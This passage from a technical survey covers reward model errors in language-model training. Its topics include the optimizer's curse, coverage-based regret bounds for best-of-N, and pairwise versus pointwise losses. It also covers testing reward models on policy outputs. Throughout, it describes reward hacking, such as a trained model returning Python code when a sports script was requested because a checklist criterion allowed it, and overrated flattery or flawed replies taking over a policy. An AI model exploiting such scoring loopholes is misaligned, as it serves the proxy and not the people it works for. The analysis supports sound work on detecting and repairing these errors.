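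Even when scores are bounded, their distribution near the maximum matters. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) treats the amount of reference probability near the highest possible score as the main influence on the effect of reweighting. Under the uniform assumption, the chance that a learned score falls within a distance d of the maximum is d. If that chance is d³ instead, high scores are rarer and more spread out, and the top-scored 1% of outputs receive 37% of the policy's probability at β = 0.1 rather than 9.5%. A bad output among them therefore does more harm at the same β.

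The theorem also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. A short run stays closer to the reference, which limits both the damage from bad top-scored outputs and the benefit from good ones. Continued training removes that limit. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to training in many steps, each of which penalises divergence only from the previous step's policy. Each step multiplies every probability by exp(η × score) and normalises, where η is the step size. If the reward model is fixed, the result after many steps is the reweighted policy whose 1/β equals the sum of the η's. Suppose a good output starts out 100 times more probable than a worse one, but the reward model scores the worse one 0.1 higher. With η = 1, the worse output becomes more probable after 47 steps.

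Li and colleagues' experiments offer some evidence that the two kinds of mistake among top-scored outputs behave differently. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a small open model, to satisfy checklists of criteria, with a larger language model as the judge. At each step they compared the top-scored answer with a strong answer by GPT-4.1 to revise the checklist. One version of the method only added finer distinctions between good answers, and another only closed loopholes that the top-scored answer had exploited. In one such loophole, a user had asked for a sports broadcast script, but the criterion required only "a script", and the model returned Python code.

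With finer distinctions alone, the win rate against GPT-4.1's answers rose quickly, peaked at around step 200 and then declined. With loophole repair alone, it stayed fairly steady but levelled off lower. The full method kept improving for all 300 steps and finished 23 percentage points ahead of repair alone. This roughly matches the table above, since finer distinctions raise the win rate that training can reach and repairs keep it from falling later. But Li and colleagues caution that one can't tell from the declining curve whether the errors came from the original checklist or from the criteria added during training.

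### Why the winner's score is too high

The reward model's errors so far have been consistent ones, such as overrating Python. Random errors that raise scores are also concentrated among the highest-scored outputs, even when the reward model is right on average about every kind of output. The highest-scored of many outputs is usually both good and overrated by chance.

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this effect in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and pick the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are equally good and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with a mean of zero. On average, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations of the noise. With ten options the excess is 1.54 standard deviations, and with 100 it is about 2.5.

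The proof works for any unbiased estimates, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives it in a few lines. Call the option with the highest estimate the winner and the option with the highest true value the best. The winner's true value is no higher than the best option's, so

winner's estimate − winner's true value ≥ winner's estimate − best option's true value

The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher than the best option's. The winner's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. The best option's error averages zero, because the best option doesn't change with the noise and its estimate is unbiased. On average, then, the winner's estimate is either correct or too high.

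Real differences between the options reduce the effect, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, their paper gave an average excess of 0.22, but that figure came from a simulation error. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) changed it to 0.54. Errors that the options share also reduce the effect, for the same reason that a shared error doesn't change the reweighted policy.

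An inflated score doesn't by itself mean a bad choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies how to pick the best treatment from a randomised experiment, distinguishes the error in the winner's estimated value from regret, which is zero whenever the chosen treatment is the best one. In the example of three equally good options, the winner's estimate is 0.85 too high, but regret is zero whichever one is chosen. A developer who takes the highest learned score among 100 samples at face value will overestimate that sample's quality, but may still have picked the best one.

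Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a high score to believe when the true score and the noise are independent. On average, the true part of the score's lead over the mean is

variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of noise)

If the true score and the noise are both normal with a variance of 1, then on average half of an output's lead in learned score comes from a higher true score. The best of 100 outputs by learned score has an average learned score of 3.5 and an average true score of 1.8, which is 0.7 lower than it would be if the reward model had no noise. Drawing more samples still helps, because the expected true score keeps rising with the learned score.

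Under the reweighted policy, independent noise leaves the distribution of true scores the same as with a noiseless reward model at the same β, because the factor exp(score/β) splits into one factor for the true score and another for the noise. But the noise increases the KL divergence, which doubles when the noise has the same variance as the true scores and both are normal. Half of that divergence then comes from favouring outputs whose noise happens to be high. With a fixed limit on divergence, the policy would gain less true quality, but its quality would still not fall as optimisation continued.

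Gao and colleagues did see true scores fall in their experiments. They concluded that either the noise violated these assumptions or something other than noise caused the fall. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this distinction to the one between interpolation and extrapolation. Noise makes results fall short of the proxy fairly predictably within its usual range, whereas pushing the proxy far beyond that range can abruptly change its relation to the goal.

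Noise can also cause a decline if it is larger for bad outputs than for good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study questions with right and wrong answers, where best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scored right answer beats the highest-scored wrong one. If both groups' scores are normal, the averages dominate at small N and the spreads dominate at large N. When right answers have the higher average but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, accuracy at first improves with N and eventually falls to zero. Yano and colleagues estimate that the wrong answers catch up at about

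N = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, their top score catches up at about N = 3,000. If their standard deviation is 1.5, it catches up at about N = 7, though the estimate is rough when N is that small.

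The reweighted policy shows the same reversal. If half of the reference's answers are right and the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.25, the share of right answers rises to 71% at β = 0.56, falls back to 50% at β = 0.28 and is nearly zero at β = 0.1. At all of these settings, the reward model gives right answers a higher score on average, but it gives a few wrong answers extremely high scores.

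The amount by which the winner's score overstates its quality depends on how noisy each score is. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that did better on a small test set. The final version's score on that set exceeded its accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. In their case the noise came from the choice of questions, so a larger set reduced it.

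A trained reward model usually gives an output the same score every time, so scoring it again reveals nothing about the error in that score. Collecting more comparisons and retraining can reduce errors caused by too little data, but some errors come from limits on what the model can represent. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a straight-line model fits its data almost perfectly on average, but the option it ranks first has a true value of zero.

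## What a low average test error guarantees

Developers rarely know which outputs a reward model overrates. They usually know its test error, which is its average error on outputs sampled from the reference policy. The optimised policy favours outputs with high learned scores, which are more likely to be overrated, so the reward model's average error on that policy's outputs can be much larger than the test error. An inequality limits how much larger it can be, based on how far the policy has moved from the reference.

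### From the reference's error to the policy's error

The score error on output y is e(y). The mean squared error, E², is the average of e(y)² over outputs drawn from the reference model, and its square root E is the root-mean-square error.

A policy's average error is the average of e(y) over outputs drawn from π. This equals the average of (π(y)/ref(y)) × e(y) over outputs drawn from the reference, because the ratio converts one set of probabilities into the other. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average square of the error is E². The average square of the ratio over the reference's outputs equals the plain average of the ratio over the policy's own outputs, which is the coverage coefficient C, here measured against the reference. So

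average error under π ≤ √(C × E²)

The reference has C = 1, so its average error is at most E. A policy that samples only from the best 1% of the reference's outputs, in their original proportions, makes each of them 100 times as likely as the reference does. Its C is therefore 100, and its average error is at most 10E. For a policy that samples only from the best one in a million, the limit is 1,000E.

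The two sides of the inequality are equal when the size of the error is proportional to the probability ratio, and the earlier three-group example very nearly meets this condition. Its flawed replies had an error of 2.94 and made up one in a million reference outputs, but half of the reweighted policy's outputs at β = 0.2. E² is then 0.0000086 and C is about 250,000, which gives a limit of 1.47. The policy's actual average error is half of 2.94, also 1.47.

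Developers usually monitor the KL divergence, but it can't replace C. C is the average of the ratio, and the divergence is the average of the ratio's logarithm, so C is always at least exp(KL) but can be far larger. The policy with the flawed replies has a divergence of 7.3 nats, from which a developer could conclude only that C is at least about 1,400.

The same inequality limits regret, the true score a policy loses relative to a comparison policy, such as an ideal one. Suppose the optimised policy has at least as high an average learned score as the comparison policy. It can have a lower true score only if the reward model overrates its outputs or underrates the comparison policy's, so

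regret ≤ √(C of the comparison policy × E²) + √(C of the optimised policy × E²)

A low E therefore guarantees little if the reference almost never produces the good outputs, or if optimisation has moved the policy far from the reference.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that no selection method, however much computing power it uses, can improve on this kind of guarantee by more than a constant factor if it can rely only on E and C. For any method, and any C from 16 up to the largest value the reference allows, there is a case in which the comparison policy has a coefficient of at most C and the method's regret is at least ¼ × √(C × E²). With E = 0.01 and C = 100, the regret is at least 0.025.

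Huang and colleagues' proof uses a reward model that scores every output 0. These scores give the method no information for choosing a policy, and Huang and colleagues then choose the true scores that hurt the resulting policy most. If that policy has moved far from the reference, they give low true scores to the outputs it produces most often, and it does worse than the reference. If it has stayed close, they give high true scores to rare outputs that a comparison policy further from the reference produces. This is a worst case. A real reward model with the same E may order most outputs correctly and cause a much smaller loss, but we can't tell that from E alone.

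### The best-of-N bound, term by term

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues bound the regret by the sum of a search term and an error term. If scores run from 0 to R, then up to constant factors

regret ≤ R × C × ln(R/E) / N + √(N × E²)

where C belongs to the comparison policy. The bound holds once N exceeds a constant multiple of C × ln(R/E).

The error term, √(N × E²), follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz argument. Best-of-N can return an output only if it draws it, and the chance of drawing an output in N attempts is at most N times its reference probability. The probability ratio therefore never exceeds N, and neither does best-of-N's coverage coefficient. (If no two outputs tie, the coefficient is exactly N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2.)

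The search term covers the risk that none of the N draws is as good as the comparison policy's outputs. The derivation uses rejection sampling to imitate the comparison policy with the same N draws. It accepts each draw with probability proportional to the ratio of the draw's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the reference model, with the ratio capped at M. The imitation misses the part of the comparison policy's probability that lies above the cap, which is at most C/M. It also fails if it accepts no draw, which happens with probability about exp(−N/M). Best-of-N returns the draw with the highest learned score, so it scores at least as high as any draw the imitation accepts. Setting M to N/ln(R/E) makes the chance of accepting no draw negligible and gives the search term.

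More draws shrink the search term and enlarge the error term. The table shows this trade-off for R = 1, C = 10 and E = 0.01. It leaves out the constants and the logarithm, so only the shape of the trade-off is meaningful.

| N | Search term | Error term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 160 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

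The best N is proportional to (R × C/E)^(2/3), again ignoring the logarithm, and gives a regret proportional to (R × C × E²)^(1/3). For a fixed C, best-of-N's guaranteed regret falls in proportion to E^(2/3), whereas the limit for the best possible method falls in proportion to E. Halving the guaranteed regret therefore requires cutting the mean squared error to an eighth with best-of-N, but only to a quarter with an ideal method. In the example, the ideal rate gives √(10 × 0.0001), or about 0.03, which is roughly a sixth of best-of-N's 0.19.

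Both parts of this result are tight in the worst case. Huang and colleagues construct problems with a small C on which the regret grows as √(N × E²), up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that for every N there is a problem on which best-of-N has regret of at least about E^(2/3).

The guarantee is better when the comparison policy's probability ratio has a maximum, K. The imitator can then set the cap at K without losing anything. The search term becomes R × exp(−N/K), so N need only be about K × ln(R/E). The regret is then proportional to E × √K, apart from a logarithmic factor. With K = 10 and E = 0.01, about 46 draws are enough, and the two terms add up to 0.08.

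Whether K is small depends on the task. If answers are simply right or wrong, the natural comparison policy samples right answers in the same proportions as the reference does. Every right answer then has the same ratio, so K equals C. If the reference is right 10% of the time, both are 10. For open-ended text, K can be far larger than C. A comparison policy that matches the reference except for putting 0.1% of its probability on a one-in-a-million output has a K of 1,000 and a C of about 2.

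Huang and colleagues ran their experiments on tasks with right and wrong answers, which they suspect is why well-tuned best-of-N did about as well as the more elaborate method they propose. The choice of reward model mattered much more than the choice of method. They sampled from Mistral-7B, a small open model, and returned the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers to each question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 12% lower than the reference model's in relative terms with the weakest of four reward models, and 64% higher with the strongest. On one question they examined, the strongest reward model gave its highest scores only to right answers, so best-of-N would stay accurate there however large N became. They acknowledge that the bound allows for much worse results.

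### An error on one output in 10,000

A reward model with a low average test error can still greatly overrate a few outputs. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the model scores 9,999 outputs in 10,000 exactly right but rates the remaining one a full point too high. Its mean squared error is 1/10,000, so its root-mean-square error is 0.01. A developer who draws 10,000 outputs has a 63% chance of including at least one overrated output, and best-of-N returns that output if its learned score is the highest.

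The same E could also come from an error of 0.1 on one output in 100. For both patterns, the table gives the average amount by which the reward model overrates best-of-N's output, assuming that overrated outputs beat all others.

| N | Error of 0.1 on 1 in 100 | Error of 1 on 1 in 10,000 | Limit, √(N × E²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.063 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.32 |
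| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.632 | 1.00 |

At N = 100, the more common, smaller error does six times as much harm as the rare one. At N = 10,000, the ratio is reversed. Neither pattern reaches the limit, which has to cover every way of distributing the same E, but each comes closest when N is near the number of draws typically needed to get one overrated output. A developer who knows only E can't tell which pattern applies.

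E is also hard to measure. A test set of 1,000 outputs has a 90% chance of containing no output with the rare error, in which case the measured E is 0. If it contains exactly one, the measured E is 0.03, three times the true value. The measured E also usually averages over prompts, while all these bounds apply to a single prompt. An overall E of 0.01 can come from an E of 0.1 on one prompt in 100 and 0 on the rest.

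### Counting misordered pairs instead

Squared error is also a weak guide to best-of-N because stretching or compressing the learned scores changes the error without changing which output is selected. Suppose true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the reward model assigns every output exactly twice its true score. The model ranks every pair of outputs correctly, so best-of-N always returns the best of its draws. But E is 0.58, and the error term for N = 100 is 5.8, even though the loss in true score can't exceed 1.

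Sriraman and Block (2026), the latter also an author of the earlier paper, therefore measure a reward model by the pairs it misorders in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They define the pairwise error, D, as an average over pairs of outputs drawn from the reference. A pair counts as 1 if the learned and true scores rank it in opposite orders, ½ if it ties under only one of the scores, and 0 otherwise. They measure performance by win rate against the reference, where the output with the higher true score wins and a tie counts as half a win.

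They argue that these measures suit the way developers train and test reward models, since comparisons show which output is better more readily than how much better it is. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the better output 99.3% of the time when the two scores differ by 5, and 99.8% of the time when they differ by 6. Very few comparisons are needed to see which output is better, but it takes a great many to tell a gap of 5 from a gap of 6. A reward model trained on comparisons can therefore easily rank outputs correctly while getting the gaps between their scores wrong.

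A reward model can also have a tiny squared error but misorder many pairs, as a construction by Sriraman and Block shows. In one version, half of the reference's outputs are equally excellent, the others have true scores within 0.005 of one another, and every learned score is randomly 0.01 too high or too low. E is 0.01, but D is at least 6%. Choosing wrongly among outputs within 0.005 of one another barely affects the average true score, but it can lower the win rate, which counts a narrow loss the same as a large one.

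With these measures, the bound for best-of-N becomes, up to constant factors,

win rate lost ≤ N × D × ln(1/D) + excess

The excess replaces the search term. It is the part of the comparison policy's probability above M times the reference's, where M = N/ln(1/D). If the comparison policy samples from the best 1% of outputs, each of those outputs is 100 times as probable as under the reference, so the excess is zero once M reaches 100. The error term now grows in proportion to N instead of √N. Best-of-N makes no output more than N times as probable as it is under the reference, and a misordered pair can change the result of at most one comparison, so best-of-N's true win rate differs from its win rate under the learned score by at most N × D.

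Sriraman and Block prove that every method faces essentially the same trade-off in the worst case, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor. If a developer knows only the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy, the achievable loss is roughly √(C × D). Sriraman and Block recommend tuning N, because a large N can still favour misordered outputs, and they propose a simple variant that removes this risk.

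"Optimal" here means that no other method has a much better guarantee, but the guarantee can still be uninformative. If the reward model misorders 10% of pairs, N × D reaches 1 at N = 10, and a win rate can't fall by more than 1. The bound is informative only if misordered pairs are considerably rarer than one in N. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't show whether they are, because it compares the reward model with individual labellers, who often disagree with one another. Even a perfect reward model would fail on many test pairs. A low D is also not reassuring for a policy without best-of-N's cap on the ratio. The flawed replies that made up more than half of the reweighted policy at β = 0.2 affect the order of only about one pair in a million.

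### Why the two results are compatible

Huang and colleagues find best-of-N suboptimal and Sriraman and Block find it optimal because the former measure loss in average true score and the latter in win rate. The hard cases behind the earlier result depend on outputs that have very high true scores but that the reference rarely produces. A policy that misses these outputs can have a much lower average score but almost the same win rate. Suppose one output in 1,000 has a true score of 10 and all the others have scores between 0 and 1. A policy that always returns the best of the others has an average score 9 points lower than a policy that finds the exceptional ones. But it still beats nearly 99.9% of the reference's outputs, so its win rate is at most about 0.1 percentage points lower.

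When every answer is either right or wrong, the two measures agree. If the reference is right with probability a and the policy with probability b, the policy's win rate is ½ + (b − a)/2, so each 10-point gain in accuracy adds 5 points of win rate. In that setting, both papers find tuned best-of-N close to optimal.

A low pairwise error guarantees very little about the average true score when scores have no upper limit. Sriraman and Block prove this with a reward model that gives the same top score to a group of outputs, say the best 1%. The scores don't distinguish the group's members, so every method favours some of them for reasons unrelated to quality. Let the true score be 0 for the favoured members, which make up one in 10,000 of the reference's outputs, and some high value T for the rest of the group. The reward model's pairwise error is 0.0001, because so few pairs include a favoured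 member. The method still loses at least 1% of T in average true score compared with a policy that avoids the favoured members. That is 0.01 points if T is 1 and 100 points if T is 10,000, although the pairwise error is the same.

The choice between the measures therefore depends on how much harm a bad output could do. For style or general helpfulness, losing narrowly and losing badly may matter about equally, so a win rate is a sensible target. If a rare output could be dangerous, its severity matters, but a win rate counts it as just one lost comparison. Sriraman and Block's win rate also treats any lead in true score as a certain win. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 0.1 wins only 52% of the time, so misordering two nearly equal outputs lowers the win rate less with real judges than in their analysis.

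Many evaluations compare a model with a strong outside model instead of with its own reference. Sriraman and Block extend their bound to that case, but only if no output is more than L times as probable under the outside model as under the reference, and the error term then grows by a factor of L. With D = 0.0001 and N = 10, an L of 100 raises N × D from 0.001 to 0.1. The probabilities that two models with different styles give to the same long reply can easily differ by much more than a factor of 100. The test pairs would then contain almost none of the outputs that the policy is compared with.

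### Errors that every answer to a prompt shares

Squared error also includes errors shared by every answer to a prompt, although these have no effect on the policy. For example, a shared error of 5 points alone gives E² = 25. Regret compares two policies on the same prompt, so the coverage bound still holds if the average error over the reference model's answers to that prompt is subtracted from each error. This can make E much smaller, so a developer using the bound should calculate E this way.

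Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study how shared errors affect training. Each answer in their data has a numerical rating, so a developer can use either a pointwise loss, which fits each rating directly, or a pairwise loss, which fits the difference between the ratings of two answers to the same prompt. They assume that each rating is the sum of a part the reward model can learn and a part that depends only on the prompt and that the model may be unable to represent.

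Differences in ratings between prompts can mislead pointwise training. Suppose the reward model can use only the length of an answer. An easy prompt has answers of length 1 and 2, rated 8 and 9. A hard prompt has answers of length 5 and 6, rated 2 and 3. The longer answer is better by one point for both prompts. But the best straight line through all four ratings slopes down by 1.35 points per unit of length, because the hard prompt has longer answers and lower ratings. A pointwise reward model would therefore score the worse answer higher for both prompts. A pairwise model is trained only on the difference within each prompt, which is +1 in both cases, so it scores the better answer higher.

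Lee and colleagues prove that this can happen no matter how many prompts the data include. For a finite set of candidate reward models, their error bound for pointwise training includes a term for the part of the ratings that no model in the set can fit, and more data doesn't remove this term. Their bound for pairwise training has no such term. They also construct a case in which, as the number of prompts grows, pointwise training continues to have some regret, while the chance that pairwise training has any regret shrinks exponentially.

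Pairwise training can do worse than pointwise training, because taking differences discards information. If nearly all the answers to a prompt are of the same kind, we can learn little from their differences about what makes an answer good, but we might learn a lot by comparing ratings across prompts. Lee and colleagues simulated this with 200 prompts and eight answers to each. Every prompt had a usual kind of answer, and each answer had a small probability of being the other kind. At a probability of 2%, only about 15% of prompts would have both kinds among their eight answers. When ratings had no prompt-only part, pointwise training had lower regret in every run in which the rarer kind could appear. As the prompt-only part grew, pairwise training came to have lower regret.

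They also tested both losses on language-model outputs. They collected 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a small Llama model, had three existing reward models rate the answers, and trained simple linear scorers on 800 of the prompts. With 64 or more rated answers per prompt, pairwise training had lower regret on the remaining prompts for all three sets of ratings. With 512 answers, its regret was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% lower.

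Those numbers are far above the four to nine answers per prompt that OpenAI's labellers ranked. The experiment also treated existing reward models' ratings as the truth, and both it and the theory use squared differences between numerical ratings. Errors shared by all answers to a prompt also cancel in the Bradley–Terry loss, but Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds there. Neither loss removes an error that varies between answers to the same prompt, such as a bonus for length or flattery.

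## Test and repair the reward model where the policy will go

A low average test error guarantees little, so a developer should test outputs in proportion to how often the optimised policy would produce them. The developer can do this before training by reweighting samples from the reference model, and once training has begun by judging the new policy's own outputs.

### Reweight samples from the reference

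For each test prompt, the procedure has four steps.

1. Draw n outputs from the reference policy and score each one with the reward model.
2. Give each output the weight exp(score/β) and divide by the sum of the weights. The result estimates how much that output, or others like it, would count under the reweighted policy.
3. Calculate the effective sample size, which is (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).
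4. Ask people to compare the outputs with the largest weights against randomly chosen outputs for the same prompt, without showing them the scores.

The effective sample size is n if all the weights are equal and close to 1 if a single output has nearly all the weight. For large n it approaches n/C, where C is the optimised policy's coverage coefficient, so step 3 also estimates the C used in the previous section's error bound. If learned scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, C is about 1/(2β). A sample of 1,000 outputs then has an effective size of about 200 at β = 0.1, 20 at β = 0.01 and 2 at β = 0.001. With an effective sample size of 2, a developer has learned almost nothing about the optimised policy and needs either many more draws or a larger β.

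The comparisons in step 4 measure the size of the error as well as its direction. Suppose each top-weighted output leads its random rival by 2 points of learned score. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that people will prefer it 88% of the time, provided the scores are on the same scale as in training. If people prefer it in only 60 of 100 comparisons, the true lead is about ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.4, and the reward model has exaggerated it by about 1.6. Allowing for sampling error, the true lead could be anywhere between about 0 and 0.85, still far below 2.

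### Judge the optimised policy's outputs too

Finding a rare flaw by sampling from the reference model takes many draws. To see a one-in-a-million kind of reply at least once with 95% confidence, a developer needs ln(0.05)/ln(0.999999) draws, or about three million. Few of those replies would need judging, since an overrated reply would be at the top of the ranking. But at 200 tokens per reply, the developer would have to generate 600 million tokens for a single prompt. If the same flaw turns up across many prompts, the developer can spread the three million draws over all of them.

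The effective sample size can look adequate even when the sample misses the flawed replies. In the earlier example, these were one in a million replies under the reference but half of those under the reweighted policy at β = 0.2. A sample of 10,000 from the reference would almost certainly contain none of them, and the formula would then give an effective sample size of about 280, when the correct figure, n/C, is 0.04.

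The same flaw is easy to find in the optimised policy's outputs. If half of its replies are flawed, five draws have a 97% chance of including at least one flawed reply; if 1% are flawed, 299 draws are needed for a 95% chance. People should therefore judge outputs at intervals throughout training, particularly because the share of an overrated group rises abruptly near its threshold.

It also helps to train a trial policy with a smaller β than the intended one and judge its replies. In the same example, flawed replies with a learned score of 2.03 would make up 1% of the policy's replies at β = 0.2 but about 75% at β = 0.1, so judging a few would be enough to find the flaw. Finding no flaw is weaker evidence than finding one, because a short run may stop before the policy starts producing the flawed replies.

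### Why benchmark accuracy predicts results poorly

Most developers choose a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Public benchmarks such as RewardBench rank reward models this way. The test outputs come from a fixed collection, so the accuracy doesn't depend on the policy that will be trained with the reward model.

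In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of optimising against it. They trained ten reward models on the same kind of data, each with a different share of the preference labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the true score and the other nine as learned scores. They optimised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against every reward model, using both best-of-N and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with no KL penalty.

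Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results for best-of-N and 0.61 with those for PPO, where 1 would mean that it ordered the reward models perfectly. Reward models of similar accuracy still produced quite different policies. These correlations may be higher than they would be for real reward models, because flipping labels at random produces reward models that differ mainly in how noisy they are, whereas real ones also differ in what they overrate.

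Wen and colleagues found that the reward model's accuracy predicted PPO results best when the test pairs compared high-ranking answers with middling ones. For best-of-N, which moved the policy less in their experiments, pairs of middling and poor answers worked better. This fits the earlier result that harder optimisation makes the top of the ranking more important. Rewriting the test prompts to differ from the training prompts made accuracy a weaker predictor of PPO results.

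Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied reward variance, the variance of the learned score over outputs sampled from the policy for one prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two sampled outputs. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO sample outputs and raise the probability of those that score above the policy's current average. If all likely outputs have nearly the same score, none is far from the average, so the policy barely changes.

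The time needed to raise the average score by a fixed amount provably grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3), where the variance is that of the scores the reward model gives to the policy's outputs. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. A reward model that ranks every output correctly can still train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives all the likely outputs almost the same score, while one that gets nearly every pair wrong can train it quickly if it scores one good output far above all the others. Near-equal scores don't hurt best-of-N, because it uses only their order.

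Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so variances can be compared only if the reward models share a scale. Even on a shared scale, the best reward model depends on the policy, because the same reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's likely outputs and nearly equal scores to another's.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with six reward models. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, supplied the true score. Five of the reward models had learned from different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and outputs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The sixth ranked all outputs perfectly, but the researchers had compressed its scores into a narrow range. After one pass through the prompts, the rise in true score had a rank correlation of 0.71 with reward variance and −0.54 with accuracy on UltraFeedback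 outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.83. These numbers are rough because they come from only six reward models, one of which was designed to show the effect.

For the first couple of passes, training on some of the imperfect reward models raised the true score faster than training on the true score did. But in longer runs with a learned score, the true score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. High variance alone isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance for every policy raised that model's own score the most, but the model was too inaccurate to raise the true score the most.

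### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

An imperfect score can train a policy faster than the true one, which suggests that some errors help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) identifies which errors do. It analyses a simplified policy with one prompt, a finite list of outputs, exact gradients and no KL penalty. Each output has a feature vector, and outputs with similar features tend to gain or lose probability together.

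When the outputs share no features, training changes the raw score that the softmax exponentiates for each output at a rate of

output's probability × (its learned score − the policy's average learned score)

An output's probability rises when its score is above average, and it rises faster if the output is already common. The paper derives five kinds of error from this.

| Error in the learned score | Condition | Effect |
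|---|---|---|
| Bad output scored above the best one | None | Harmful, since the policy can end up at the bad output |
| Bad output scored between the policy's average and the best output | Bad output starts out more probable than the best one | Harmful, since training can stall there |
| Wrong score that is still below the policy's starting average | Output isn't the best one | Usually benign, since the output loses probability anyway |
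| Any wrong score on improbable outputs | Training is short enough | Benign |
| Mediocre output scored low | Mediocre output starts out more probable than the best one | Beneficial, since training reaches the best output sooner |

The claim about improbable outputs seems to contradict the earlier calculation in which a one-in-a-million group took over the policy. The difference is training time. Shang and colleagues compare a policy trained on the learned score with one trained on the true score, when the two scores disagree only on some set of outputs. They prove that the probability of any group of outputs differs by at most ε between the two policies up to time T if the set's combined starting probability is at most

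2ε / (Δ × exp(10B²T))

Here Δ is the largest score error, B is the largest size of any output's feature list, and T is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. With Δ and B both 1 and ε = 0.01, the set can have a probability of about one in 1.1 million at T = 1, but only one in 24 billion at T = 2. At the simulations' learning rate of 0.1, T = 1 is ten steps. This is a worst-case guarantee, so the two policies may stay close for much longer.

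For example, suppose all but one in a million of a policy's replies are good, and the flawed ones have a learned score 1 point higher. If good and flawed replies share no features, then by the rate formula, flawed replies make up half of the policy's output at a T of about 500,000, or five million steps at the same learning rate. The error would be disastrous in an unlimited run, but no realistic run is long enough for it to do harm.

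Two things can make the takeover faster in a real language model. First, the proposition applies only if the combined probability of all wrongly scored outputs is below a limit. If a reward model overrates flattery in general, mild flattery may make up several percent of the reference's outputs, and the condition then fails for the whole set, including its rare extremes. Second, real outputs share features, so raising the probability of mild flattery can also raise the probability of stronger flattery.

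The error is beneficial only when training could otherwise stall on a mediocre output. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, the best output has a score of 1 and a starting probability of 5%, a mediocre output has a score of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and three bad outputs with scores of −1 share the remaining 45%. The policy's average score starts at 0, so the best output's raw score (logit) initially grows at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, while the mediocre one's grows eight times as fast, at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The policy soon produces almost nothing but the mediocre output. Its average score is then close to 0.8, almost all of its samples score close to that average, and training stalls.

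If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre output a reward of −1, the policy's average reward starts at −0.9. The best output's raw score then rises at a rate of 0.095 while the mediocre output's falls at 0.05, and the policy moves directly to the best output.

They prove that the time saved has no upper limit as p, the best output's starting probability, approaches zero. Escaping the mediocre output takes time at least on the order of p^(−14/13), while the direct route takes at most on the order of 1/p. The ratio of these bounds grows very slowly as p shrinks. Ignoring constants, it is about 3 when p is one in a million, so the theorem doesn't show that the detour usually multiplies training time by a large factor. The delay gets worse if the best and mediocre outputs have opposing features, and may disappear if their features are similar.

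Errors in the reward can help only by speeding up training. With unlimited training, no error can improve on the true score, because the policy it produces is by definition the best one for the penalised objective. A developer also can't easily introduce helpful errors on purpose, because identifying the mediocre outputs would require an accurate score.

Tasks with automatic checks are an exception, because there the developer decides whether to give partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on prompts with two formatting constraints. One version gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When the model started out much better at one constraint, partial credit could leave it satisfying only that one, whereas the all-or-nothing score could teach it both. But in about half of the all-or-nothing runs with that pair of constraints,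 the model learned neither, because too few of its samples met both for training to get started. When the two constraints were about equally easy at first, both versions tended to work.

### An accuracy measure that forgives harmless errors

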